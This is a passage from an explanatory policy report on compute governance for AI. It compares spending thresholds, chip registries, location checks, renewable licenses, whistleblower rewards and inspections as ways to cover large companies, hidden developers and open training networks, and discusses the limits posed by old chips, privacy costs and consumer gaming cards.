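| Hidden developer | 10^25 | None | $20 million | None | Not covered |

The spending rule works better for the companies in the second and third rows, which a government would probably want to know about, but worse for the open network. Adding up the contributors' spending would not help much, because the $400 million total is still below the limit and there may be no company for the rule to apply to.

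A spending rule could also cover companies that spend a lot on AI but train nothing dangerous, such as a carmaker working on self-driving software. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach needs either a careful definition of the spending that counts or a further test of what the company is building. As capable models get cheaper to develop, more of them will come from companies below any given spending limit. Lawmakers can lower the limit, but eventually startups will raise the same objection they raise against low compute thresholds.

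For the next few years, though, company rules are probably the best way to regulate the companies most likely to build the first models with a dangerous new ability. These companies are easy to find, already have auditors and have a lot to lose. The rules' effect will depend on the duties they impose and the penalties for violations. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

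### Why researchers combine the measures

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how rival countries could check each other's large AI projects without exposing their secrets, a harder problem than domestic law. It proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The layers are largely independent, so a country that defeated one would still have to get past the others.

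If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and all six were fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98 percent.

But the three hardware layers can only monitor chips that inspectors know about. If a violation took place entirely on undeclared chips, only the three layers that rely on people could detect it. By the same arithmetic, their combined chance of detecting it would be 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88 percent. A mix of technical and human methods is therefore better than six technical ones. Baker and colleagues warn that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, and that all of them need safeguards against abuse.

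The same reasoning applies to domestic rules, because different measures reach different developers.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Large company | Hidden developer | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposal | Yes | Reveals missing chips | Lists data-center chips, but not who is training together |
| Location checks | Nvidia's tool in limited use; Chip Security Act before Congress | Yes, for exported chips | Yes, for exported chips | Only contributors with covered chips |
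| Renewable licenses | No working prototype | Yes | Yes, on new chips | Yes, on new chips |
| Cloud customer checks | Law for some foreign customers; otherwise mostly voluntary | If it rents | If it rents | Weakly, since each contributor may rent little |
| Whistleblower rewards | Bill, apparently not enacted | Yes | Yes, especially if many people know | Hardly |
| Inspections | Some for exported chips | Yes | If inspectors have a lead | One contributor at a time |
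| Company rules | Law in California, with a compute test | Yes | Only if it is large and known | No |

Several overlapping measures cover large companies, and most of them already exist in some form. The measures that apply to a hidden developer are incomplete, but they could become quite effective if governments used them together. For instance, a location check might show that a chip has gone missing, and a reward might lead someone to say where it went. Coverage is weakest in the last column, because only renewable licenses could stop an open network without an organizer, and they are the furthest from being ready.

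*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly finds that the mechanisms governments would need most for treaties are the least mature. It suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. That is a more realistic standard, provided somebody regularly checks the chips.

### Old chips, privacy, cost and home computers

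Any rule on new chips leaves out chips that people already own. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have, those sold before a rule takes effect will make up 40 percent of the stock after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. The problem therefore shrinks quickly for export controls, which concern a country's total computing power.

Controls that apply only to new chips would not prevent a single training run, because existing chips could support hundreds of runs of 10^26 operations at once, and better methods will let developers do more with them each year. Old chips do wear out, and most belong to large companies that have no reason to hide them. Location software can probably work on many of these chips, but a license meter that has to be built into the chip can't be added to them. This is a good reason to register existing chips early,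 even if more advanced controls come later.

The loss of privacy depends on the measure. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A running total of chip-hours reveals more, and would be useful to a company's competitors. A processor that inspects everything entering and leaving a chip would be far more intrusive, especially if a foreign government could read the results. Customers outside the United States may reasonably ask why an American agency should audit their hardware, and some may buy other chips instead. Governments could limit what they collect and who sees it, but customers would have to trust them to keep to those limits.

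The burden also falls unevenly. Using half a percent of a chip's transistors adds little cost, and an audit costs little per chip in a large data center, but a university lab with 20 chips might need much the same paperwork and audit visit as a company with 10,000. Nvidia's new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to their American competitors. Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small owners, though every exemption makes the measures less useful against training spread over many small sites.

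Home computers are the hardest to regulate. The contributors to Pluralis-8B used mostly gaming cards, which chip rules aimed at data-center hardware don't cover. Registering gaming cards would mean keeping records on millions of households, and most democracies would never accept inspecting the cards.

So far this has mattered little, because runs on such cards have stayed far below any threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would still take about 290,000 cards. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, about 1,300 cards would be enough to train an equally capable model after three years, and an open network could plausibly recruit that many gamers. Governments that rely on rules for data-center chips would have about three years to prepare for models those rules don't cover.
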